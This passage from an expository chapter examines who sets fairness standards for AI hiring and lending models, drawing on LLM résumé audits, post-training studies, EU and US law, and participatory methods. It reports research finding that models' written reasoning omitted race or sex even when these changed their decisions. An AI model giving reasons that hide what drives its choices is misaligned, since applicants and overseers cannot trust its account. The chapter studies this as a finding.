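The weights can also depend on who produces the most data. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a hypothetical AI assistant for people who review scientific papers. A professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, and a junior researcher who works 60 hours a week writes 400-word ones. If the developers treat length as a sign of thoroughness and collect more data from the professor, the assistant will work better for professors, who will then use it more. The chapter calls this the inversion problem, in which what people do depends on their circumstances as well as on what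 they know and want. The developers could sample each kind of reviewer separately, but they would need more data to reach the same overall quality.

### Language models as hiring managers

General-purpose language models raise the same issue on a larger scale, because people use a single model for hiring, lending advice and many other tasks. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then adjust it in post-training with example answers and ratings of its output. The label is now something like "a good answer" rather than "hired" or "repaid", and developers influence what counts as good when they choose the examples, the raters and the raters' instructions. The instructions matter more because raters often disagree about what is fair.

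In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how large language models screen job applicants. They took real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked each model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt gave little other context, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

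When given details from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered interviews to Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than to white candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing first removed the gap, but it returned when they were told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent identity.

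Later audits have mostly found bias in favour of women and minorities. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name. The only 2023 model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three decision tasks and found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities.

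*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. In it, 29 models chose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations, using résumés that stated each candidate's sex, race and disability status. The table compares the paper's estimates for the 20 post-trained models with those from audit studies of human employers.

| Candidate | Human employers | Post-trained language models |
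|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | 4% more positive responses | Chosen 13% more often |
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer | Chosen 9% more often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | Chosen 6% less often |

The effects are smaller than they may sound, since a model that chooses women 13 per cent more often than men picks the woman about 53 times in 100 when two candidates are otherwise identical. Only the result for race reverses the pattern among human employers, because employers in those studies already slightly favoured women on average.

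*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested how the wording of job advertisements affected six open models. Language that stressed traits such as assertiveness lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered non-white candidates' scores considerably more. When the models played job-seekers, the exclusionary wording also made the non-white characters less likely to express interest, as it might discourage real applicants. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash penalised minority freelancers more heavily when their reputation was weaker or their skills only partly matched the project.

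### Has training added a standard?

A model that only reproduced past hiring decisions would favour the groups that employers have favoured. If it favours other groups instead, something else has shaped its output, and post-training is the obvious candidate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* notes that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version, or check whether the preference for women holds in stereotypically male occupations as well as female ones.

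Wang, Shen and Thaler made the first comparison using ten pairs of base and post-trained models. After post-training, the advantages for women and for Black candidates were about five times as large. This is good evidence that post-training matters, but not that it introduced a new view of fairness. The base models already leaned slightly the same way, and they responded so little to qualifications that their choices were close to random. Post-training multiplied the weight on each qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5, so relative to those weights, the advantage for women grew by only about 10 to 50 per cent. Much of the change may therefore reflect greater sensitivity to everything in a résumé.

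*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also tested ten pairs of base and post-trained models, but signalled race and sex through names, and found a smaller effect. Post-training raised the callback rates of Black and female applicants by only 1 to 1.5 points, and the racial shift came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their base versions had favoured white applicants by about 7 points, while their post-trained versions were nearly neutral. In these two cases, post-training seems to have removed a historical bias without creating the opposite one. Post-training affected older applicants more consistently, increasing the penalty against them in eight of the ten models.

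GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training and still favoured white men, so if post-training explains the later reversal, its content must have changed. The text used to train the base models may also have changed. Gao and colleagues did not test either possibility.

The models may also be inferring ability. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that the models gave women and Black candidates more credit for the same skills, as an employer might if they assumed these candidates had overcome more to acquire them. The models penalised the same groups when a résumé listed no work experience. This pattern could arise without any aim of correcting past discrimination. Karvonen and Marks tested a simpler explanation, that phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page had led models to favour these groups, but the bias persisted after they removed those phrases.

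If developers did add a standard, they applied it unevenly. Most of the older models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* set lower salaries for women, but overall the older models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo speculate that the models overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. That would fit a standard that covers hiring, a familiar test of bias, but not pay, which is a less familiar one.

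The treatment of disability may have a similar origin. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined 110,295 safety examples used to post-train Olmo 3, an open model. Examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34 per cent rarer than those for gender and 40 per cent rarer than those for race. The link between this shortage and the penalty is a correlation in one family of models. If the shortage does explain the penalty, the developers gave disabled candidates a weaker standard without deciding to.

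Whatever its cause, the 53 to 47 preference is a poor correction for the 50/20 record. It cannot help women who never applied, and it does not correspond to any estimate of how many female applicants employers had wrongly rejected.

### When groups should be treated differently

The standard in the hiring audits is that identical résumés should get identical treatment whatever the candidate's group. That is sensible for most jobs but not for every question. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, treat this as a symptom of a wider failure to distinguish fair differentiation from prejudice. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded models for ignoring group differences.

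One test has eight parts with 2,000 questions each. The correct answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. In one example, a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model must say which item the shop may refuse to allow at an interview. The correct answer is a baseball cap, because American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious dress such as a hijab.

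Let *A* be the number of questions, out of the 1,000 where a difference matters, on which the model picks the right group. Let *W* be the number, out of the other 1,000, on which it wrongly picks one. The two scores are

difference awareness = *A* / 1,000

contextual awareness = *A* / (*A* + *W*)

If *A* is 600 and *W* is 200, the scores are 0.6 and 0.75. A model that always answers that the groups are alike scores zero for difference awareness.

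GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B were nearly perfect on popular older benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on the newer ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually made its difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation might, after such an instruction, say that neither sex was.

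Models may recognise more differences than these scores suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models default to equal treatment when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it in a single step. Separating the two tasks improved results for ten models on four benchmarks.

Four of the eight parts concern facts, such as law or employment statistics, and the other four depend on values. In one of the value-based parts, the question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white Americans among management analysts, and the answer marked correct is Black Americans. By this standard, under-representation is enough to justify extra effort, whatever its cause. The same reasoning would make the 50/20 record grounds for increasing the number of women in all five histories, including the one where the difference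 is unrelated to past restrictions. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that people may dispute these values and let users choose which parts to apply.

Together with the hiring audits, these results suggest that developers have not given their models one coherent standard. GPT-4o favoured Black candidates when the prompt told it to ignore race, and often overlooked group differences when the correct answer depended on them.

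### What developers publish

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models should behave, and argues that public clarity about this behaviour matters for fairness as well as safety. The company had revised the document partly in response to outside feedback, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The rules in that version include "Uphold fairness", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule could mean ignoring a candidate's sex or correcting for past exclusion, so its effect depends on how OpenAI trains and tests for it.

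Anthropic publishes a system card with its models to report on testing. The 2026 cards for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 list the same three topics under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, and election integrity. Anthropic describes political even-handedness as treating competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It announced this standard while the US government was campaigning against what it called "woke AI".

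The question-answering benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In one item, a man with a new briefcase and a man in a wheelchair enter a lawyer's office, and the model has to say who could not understand the discussion. The right answer is that there is not enough information. The benchmark is a good test of unsupported assumptions about a group, but it does not test which job applicants a model would select for interview. None of the three headings refers to hiring, and a model could pass this test, treat political views evenly and still favour one group of applicants.

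### Should developers decide?

Developers have real advantages in setting the standard, starting with their access to the system. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the hiring bias in open models by editing their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt. As in the debiased recommender of college majors, they found a direction *u* that separates, for example, men from women, but they moved each activation *v* along it to the midpoint *b* between the two groups instead of to zero:

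*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. An employer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot make this edit, but the model's developer can. The developer would still have to decide where to use the edit, since a model edited to ignore group differences may do worse on questions like the one about the hijab.

Developers can also act quickly. Within three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring white candidates to slightly favouring Black ones and then to no significant gap, although the audit does not show that OpenAI intended each change. Because developers compete, an employer who dislikes one model's results can switch to another.

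But competition gives applicants little protection. *Whose?* distinguishes a system's users from the people its decisions affect, and here applicants are affected by a model that the employer chooses. Switching to another provider's model may not change much either. Bone and colleagues counted how often at least nine of their ten models, each from a different provider, chose a rival over the same candidate. If each model had chosen independently with even odds, this would have happened to about 1 per cent of candidates. It happened to 5.6 per cent with the base models and 17.3 per cent with the post-trained ones.

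Most of that increase came from the models' agreement about qualifications, which is partly a good thing. But the rate was higher for the older candidates, at 20.1 per cent, than for the younger ones, at 14.5 per cent. Even if each model's bias is small, a penalty that many models share can keep someone out of most firms that use them, whereas a prejudiced employer can turn that person away from one firm.

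Applicants also have no say in the standard and usually cannot find out what it is. A model's written reasons may omit the factor that changed its decision, as Karvonen and Marks found, and few developers release their training data. Olmo 3 was the only model family in Wang, Shen and Thaler's sample with fully open training data. Developers could fix part of this by publishing hiring audits and stating which result they would count as unbiased. But neither a developer nor a single employer could easily measure how much a model's biases overlap with those of competing models. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits across firms.

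## Standards set by law

A regulator who audits hiring models has to know which results are unlawful. That depends largely on how the law treats history, which differs between the two ideals of equality that lawyers use.

Formal equality means treating like cases alike. An employer meets it by judging every applicant by the same rules, and does not have to ask why one group has fewer qualifications. Substantive equality means that people should have comparable chances in practice, so the law also has to remove disadvantages left by earlier injustice. Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, who argued that freeing a person after years in chains and bringing him to the starting line of a race does not make the race fair.

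In the 50/20 record, the refusals in the history of exclusion violate formal equality. Under that standard, an employer has little to correct in the other histories, because every woman who applied got the job. Under substantive equality, there is reason to act wherever past restrictions caused the gap, though the right action varies. Ending word-of-mouth recruitment might reach discouraged women, and better access to education would help those who never trained. Positive action changes the result directly. Wachter and colleagues cite Northern Ireland's equal split of Catholic and Protestant police officers as a lawful example. These measures don't settle what an employer owes a woman who no longer wants the job.

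### Treatment and impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. In disparate impact, a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason, whatever the employer intended. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but neither requires proof of intent.

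A minimum height for a job is a typical case of indirect discrimination, since it excludes more women than men. In the EU, once a claimant has shown the disadvantage, the employer must either disprove it or justify the rule as a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A fire service might justify a physical requirement for safety reasons. American employment law follows a similar sequence. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, but the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

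Disparate impact fits trained models better than disparate treatment does. If a developer removes the column for sex and the model still reproduces the gap from other features, probably nobody intended the result. But a claimant still has to choose whom to compare. The table shows the women's success rate divided by the men's in the 50/20 record, using three groups. In 1978, American agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

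| History | Among applicants | Among qualified people | Among all 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Discouragement | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Adapted wants | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Lost qualification | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Independent difference | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A judge who compares the people hired with those who applied will find a disparity only if employers excluded women. A judge who compares the people hired with everyone who was qualified will also find a disparity where women were discouraged or lost interest, but will find one even where the difference has nothing to do with past restrictions.

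The two doctrines can also conflict. An employer that lowered the cut-off for women to avoid a disparate impact would be treating applicants differently because of their sex. Since 1991, Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a court regarded a hiring model's score as a test result, raising every woman's score from 0.2 to 0.5 could be unlawful even where employers had excluded women. Choosing a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health model, avoids that problem because the model then applies one rule to everyone.

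### The aim of EU law

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law is meant to achieve substantive equality. They rely on scholarship, judgments of the European Court of Justice and the ban on indirect discrimination. The ban is persuasive evidence, since there would be little reason to forbid a neutral rule because of its effects if the law were meant only to secure equal treatment.

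They then apply this reading to bias-preserving metrics, which a perfect classifier always satisfies. An accurate model that satisfies such a metric will often reproduce the disparity in its labels. They argue that in a field with a known history of inequality, a claimant could therefore establish an apparent case of indirect discrimination by pointing to the historical disparity. The employer would then have to justify the metric and might fail to show that it was necessary, because a bias-transforming metric could serve the same aim with less harm.

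Wachter and colleagues do not think bias-preserving metrics are illegal. They recommend these metrics for diagnosing a model's errors, and accept them for decisions where the labels are reliable, as with biopsy results, or where a court has already found the disparity justified. For other decisions, they want developers to prepare a justification before anyone sues.

The argument about historical disparity seems hasty. A court would presumably consider how the model treats applicants as well as its training data, and an employer can count its own selections. The argument about necessity depends on the employer's or lender's aim. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a bank has a legitimate interest in lending only to people who can repay, and equal approval rates might serve that interest less well. Their argument is stronger for the 50/20 record, where the label is an earlier employer's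 decision, because an employer can hardly defend a model by saying that it needs to repeat past appointments.

They also admit that the law has not settled what organisations must do to achieve substantive equality. Some scholars infer a duty of prevention from the ban on indirect discrimination, and would apply it even to organisations that did not cause the inequality. Such a duty would undermine part of Sears's successful defence, which depended on the employer not having caused women's lack of interest. But courts have so far recognised specific duties only in a few areas, such as reasonable accommodation for disabled workers. Scholars still disagree about whether the law should repair past harm, distribute goods equally or accommodate diversity, and about how much previously favoured groups may lose. So an employer who accepts that EU law aims at substantive equality still does not know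 whether to select 20, 35 or 50 women.

### Bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places further duties on the developers of high-risk systems, which include systems for recruitment and for evaluating people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). *Article 10* (European Commission) requires developers to examine their data for biases that could threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. These duties apply especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when a hiring model's choices become the next year's training data.

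The data must also be representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for their purpose. The 50/20 record could meet these requirements because every entry is correct and nobody is missing. Lawmakers seem to have foreseen this difficulty, since the explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* warns that biases can be inherent in data, "especially when historical data is being used", and can perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination.

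Article 10 names no fairness metric and no target for selection rates. It refers developers to the discrimination that other EU laws prohibit, so where those laws are unclear, Article 10 is too. It also requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and this less prominent duty may prove more useful. An employer would then have to decide whether the label in the 50/20 record stands for qualification, present interest or only past hiring, and a regulator could challenge the answer.

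These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring and lending. For high-risk systems that fall under EU product-safety law, they start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. Until then, a rejected applicant can still rely on ordinary non-discrimination law.

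The Omnibus also widened a permission to use sensitive data, such as race or health, to detect and correct bias. The permission previously covered only developers of high-risk systems, but now also covers organisations that use those systems and developers and users of other AI systems. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data secure, and delete them after correcting the bias. Sex is not in the EU's list of specially protected data, so an employer could already count the women in the 50/20 record without this permission, but would need it for an equivalent count by race.

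Lawmakers called bias correction a substantial public interest in the same regulation, but specified that the wider permission creates no duty to correct bias. A company that does not develop a high-risk system may therefore look for a racial gap and correct it, but this provision does not require it to do either.

### American orders and the credit rule

The US government has moved towards formal equality. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that on 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC (the agency that sued Sears) and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's guidance on assessing adverse impact in hiring software had also disappeared. Trump argued that the doctrine presumes discrimination from unequal results, even without a discriminatory policy or intent, and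 so pressures employers to balance their workforces by race when they should judge people as individuals.

The order could change what federal agencies do, but it could not repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to expressly allow disparate-impact claims, so workers can still sue. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips therefore expected few or no new cases of this kind from federal agencies, but more from state agencies and private claimants.

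In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit through a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau reasoned that the statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics does not refer to an action's effects. Supporters welcomed the rule as a return to the statute's text. In Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), they also argued that it would make enforcement more rigorous about evidence and more practical for lenders, including those that use algorithms to approve loans.

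The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the rule (Orrick, 2026). Critics, including state attorneys general and members of Congress, said the change contradicted the statute's text, purpose and history and would weaken protection against discrimination.

Two other parts of the rule affect people missing from lending data. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the ban on discouraging applicants now focuses on statements of an intent to discriminate rather than on consumers' negative impressions. A business owner who doesn't apply because a bank has refused most of her neighbours may have good reason to expect a refusal, but no statement to complain about. In *Teamsters*, by contrast, the Supreme Court considered an employer's conduct as well as its words. The bureau also decided that encouraging one group to apply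 does not count as discouraging others, which should make it easier for lenders to reach out to people who expect a refusal.

The other change limits special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer credit to groups that have lacked it. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, describes this as practically eliminating for-profit programmes for historically underserved populations. The bureau thus lifted a duty to avoid unequal effects and also took away one of the ways lenders could correct them voluntarily.

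Courts may not accept the bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to agencies. That ruling weakens the authority of both the new rule and the older agency rules that supported disparate impact.

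Some states have kept or added their own standards. An amendment to Illinois's human rights law, in effect from January 2026, forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in effect from October 2025, also cover unintended effects. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore have to check for disparities that federal agencies no longer pursue.

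### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main American test of these questions is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software helps employers screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against applicants like him.

Workday argued that it was not the applicants' employer. According to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its software. If a developer can be liable for screening decisions, it cannot leave the standard of fairness entirely to the employers who buy its model.

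Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, so other applicants over 40 could join. Workday had objected that employers use its tools in different ways, but she treated the screening system as one policy at this stage.

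In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal law on age discrimination gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had already taken that view, but the district court hearing Mobley's case had ruled the opposite way in 2017. Workday argued that the 2017 decision should no longer stand after *Loper Bright*. The AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an advocacy group for older Americans, asked to file a brief opposing Workday. The judge allowed the age claims to continue.

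In June 2026, she also let claims proceed under California law. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover applicants outside California who sought jobs elsewhere, but People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed In Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company could be liable for conduct at its California headquarters. Lawyers at Duane Morris stress that the decision was not a ruling on the merits, so whether Workday's tools discriminated remains undecided.

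The case still shows why the dispute over disparate impact matters. If federal law covered only intentional discrimination, the court would have ended most of the federal case when it dismissed the intentional discrimination claim, before anyone could examine how the software treats applicants.

### Refusing a correction also sets a standard

The government also objects to corrections in language models. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments, and the order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as such an ideology. As evidence of the problem, Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in its pictures. The order applies only to government purchases.

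The complaint had some basis, given Gemini's pictures of Nazis and the preferences that auditors later found in language models' hiring decisions. Someone committed to formal equality has good reason to object to both.

But an uncorrected model is not neutral. A screening model trained on the 50/20 record scores men at 0.5 and women at 0.2. An employer who uses these scores as a measure of suitability adopts the WYSIWYG assumption, while a law that required equal selection rates would in effect adopt WAE. No one can use accuracy to choose between these assumptions without first specifying what the score is meant to measure.

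In another order, issued in December 2025, Trump objected that a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which had not yet taken effect, might force models to produce false results. Where women were excluded, a score of 0.5 for women incorrectly predicts who was hired but correctly estimates who is qualified.

Formal equality is better defended as a protection against mistakes than as a neutral rule. An employer usually can't tell which history produced a gap, and a rule against adjusting scores by group protects individual men from losing a job because someone guessed wrongly. This protection matters, especially if the gap may be independent of past restrictions. But the question is who should bear the risk of a mistake, and if employers did exclude women, the same rule leaves the women they excluded at a disadvantage.

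### Democratic authority and adapted views

Wachter and colleagues think that developers should not settle such questions alone, and that courts and legislators with democratic legitimacy should help decide them publicly. Law has advantages over a developer's private choice because people can read it, challenge it in court and vote out those who made it, and because it binds competing firms alike.

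But some legal standards have more democratic support than others. Elected members of the European Parliament and ministers from national governments adopted the Digital Omnibus. The CFPB answers to an elected president, but it reinterpreted an existing statute without a new vote in Congress. The opposing comments do not show what the public thought, because people who comment on a banking rule are not a representative sample.

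A deeper objection is that voters may share the adapted views that the law is supposed to correct. Suppose the 50 qualified women in the 50/20 record vote on a measure to open the well-paid job to women, and each supports it only if she wants the job. All 50 would vote for it if employers had excluded them, but only 20 would if their wants had adapted. The measure would get the least support where the restriction had affected women's wants most. Judges may not be a reliable safeguard either, since Schultz and Petterson found that judges often assumed women's preferences had formed before any employer was involved.

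People can vote for options they would not choose in their own careers, though. Most of the American students in the experiment on college majors objected to gender stereotypes, even though their own choices partly followed them. A woman who does not want a job may vote to open it to her daughter. Legislators in India reserved village posts for women before preferences had changed, and girls' aspirations were closer to boys' in villages that women had led.

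This answers the claim that democratic law can only repeat adapted preferences, but it does not show that a majority will choose to correct them. Elections also leave out some of the people with the most at stake, such as girls whose ambitions are still forming and applicants abroad whom an American company's model rejects.

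## Standards set by the people affected

Another proposal is to let the people a system judges choose the standard for correcting it, whether or not they can vote where its developer is based. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical (2020)* gives as one reason that a fairness constraint imposed from above has drawbacks, and the groups most affected may not want it.

Researchers have tried asking people directly what is fair, inferring a standard from their choices between examples, and bringing people together to deliberate.

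### Asking people what is fair

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) worked with 18 people who had no training in AI. Each described in their own words what would make a credit-rating model fair, then turned the description into a measurable criterion with help from a prototype tool and the researchers.

The participants produced 47 criteria. Eighteen, the largest group, concerned how the model uses facts about a person, and ten of these banned the use of certain facts, such as sex, foreign-worker status or having a telephone. Another 15 applied a ready-made metric, but only two of them applied it to age or sex. One participant, for example, wanted creditworthy unskilled workers to have the same chance of a good rating as other creditworthy people.

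People evidently care about groups that the usual metrics overlook. But banning sex as a model input may not achieve what the ban's supporters want, because other inputs can reproduce part of the gap between men and women. The model would still pass a test that checks only whether it uses sex as an input.

People's answers also change as they learn more. In *I think this is fair (2025)*, 26 lay participants set fairness standards for credit rating, and some changed their minds about which features mattered most as they went on. Anyone using these standards then has to choose between the participants' first answers and their later ones.

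A survey can also miss the people with the most at stake. Twelve of Luo and colleagues' 18 participants had already been approved for a loan, and five had no experience of borrowing. Such a sample could easily leave out discouraged borrowers, who are also missing from lenders' data.

### Raters who disagree

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied how judgments of fairness differ between groups. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of often toxic comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete only one. Lerner and colleagues chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed, so their results probably exaggerate how much people disagree in general.

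Raters whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting different treatment, compared with raters who had a degree. If 40 in 100 graduates accepted it, about 35 in 100 of the high-school group would. Political independents were also less likely than Democrats to accept it. Age made a difference too, but the paper's table and text give opposite directions for its effect. Race, sex and LGBTQ+ identity had no significant effect on raters' own opinions, but race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect their guesses about the average American's opinion.

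Lerner and colleagues then trained separate models on different groups' answers. For most pairs they had only the raters' guesses about the average American, so the models learned those instead of personal opinions. Models trained on raters of different sexes, races and ages performed differently on the same test, but the model trained on a group's answers was not always the best at predicting them. On a measure where random guessing scores 50 per cent, the model trained on non-white raters scored 55.6 per cent at predicting non-white raters' answers, while the model trained on white raters scored 58.4 per cent.

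A single model trained on everyone's answers gives more weight to groups that supply more of them. Lerner and colleagues also tried giving each group's model an equal vote. This raised accuracy from 63.0 to 68.4 per cent for white raters and from 56.5 to 60.5 per cent for non-white raters, but the gap between the groups grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points even though their votes counted equally. The researchers also still had to decide which groups got a vote.

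### Learning a standard from choices

Comparisons spare people from having to choose a formula. Suppose a woman sees two models trained on the 50/20 record. One reproduces the record without error and has a gap of 30 percentage points between men and women. The other selects both at the same rate, but its decisions differ from the record for 15 per cent of people. If she judges a model by

cost = error rate + λ × gap

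then she prefers the second model when λ is above 0.5, meaning that she would accept more than half a point of error to remove one point of the gap. Further comparisons would narrow down her λ.

In the question, however, every departure from the record counts as an error, even if employers had excluded qualified women. Whoever writes the comparisons has therefore decided what counts as an error before anyone makes a choice.

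WeBuildAI, a participatory project, helped the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue decide where to send donated food by asking people to choose repeatedly which of two organisations should receive a donation. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making (2017)*, the voters were representatives of donor and recipient organisations, delivery volunteers and the charity's staff. The data reanalysed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment (2026)* contain 45 choices from each of 19 participants. The organisations differed in seven respects, including local poverty, income and distance from the donor.

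From these choices, a program can estimate how much each participant cares about each feature. In a simple version,

score of A − score of B = *w* · (features of A − features of B)

where *w* is the participant's set of weights. If she is indifferent between two organisations when one is five miles further away but serves an area with 10 points more poverty, a point of poverty is worth half a mile to her. Many participants answered as many as 100 comparisons, and their models then predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. When a donation arrives, the participants' models vote on where it should go.

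The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the designers reported that the process improved procedural fairness and the distribution of food. But the people who would eat the food did not vote. Recipient organisations represented them, and a pantry manager may judge a donation differently from a hungry family.

### Deliberation and its limits

People who answer comparisons separately never have to defend their views to one another. In *Komitee Equal Shares (2025)*, a project for dividing a public budget, citizens met to discuss what mattered to them. The values they agreed on became parameters of the algorithm that chose which projects to fund. The citizens also voted individually, and each then received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their share of a virtual budget.

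Few projects give participants this much control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design (2023)* reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI and found that most projects consulted people about details of a system but didn't let them make the key design decisions.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices? (2020)* argues that relying too much on individual preferences can create "only a facade of democracy". It accepts that collecting preferences can build trust when people have roughly equal power and resources. In its main example, a system that assigns pupils to schools, families can rank the schools on offer but cannot use the ranking to ask for a better one. Similarly, a woman who compares two hiring models cannot use her answer to ask for free training or better pay in her present work.

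### Why judgments of fairness might adapt

All these methods rely on what people think is fair, which may be a better guide than what they want for themselves. The students who preferred biased recommendations mostly objected to gender stereotypes. But if deprivation can lower what someone wants, it can also lower what she thinks she is owed. Jayamma, the kiln worker, saw nothing wrong with her husband keeping his earnings for himself.

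Suppose a developer asks the 30 women who lost interest in the well-paid job whether the 50/20 division is fair, and they say it is. Before relying on their answer, the developer needs to know whether the restriction shaped it. She can ask the women to reflect on that, but the restriction may have shaped their reflection too. If she asks other people whether to trust the women, she also has to ask whether to trust those people's judgment.

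This is a regress, because each check on a judgment relies on another judgment that also needs checking. The developer can stop at one judgment and accept it, or she can bring in a standard that isn't based on preferences. If she stops, she needs a reason for stopping there.

### What women pay themselves

Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. *Gender Differences in Entitlement* (O'Brien, Major and Gilbert, 2012) describes a 1984 study by Brenda Major and colleagues in which students did clerical work for 20 minutes, then privately paid themselves what they thought was fair. Men took more than $3 on average and women less than $2. In a follow-up, the researchers gave everyone $4 and asked them to do as much work as they thought fair in return. The women worked longer, did more and were more accurate than the men.

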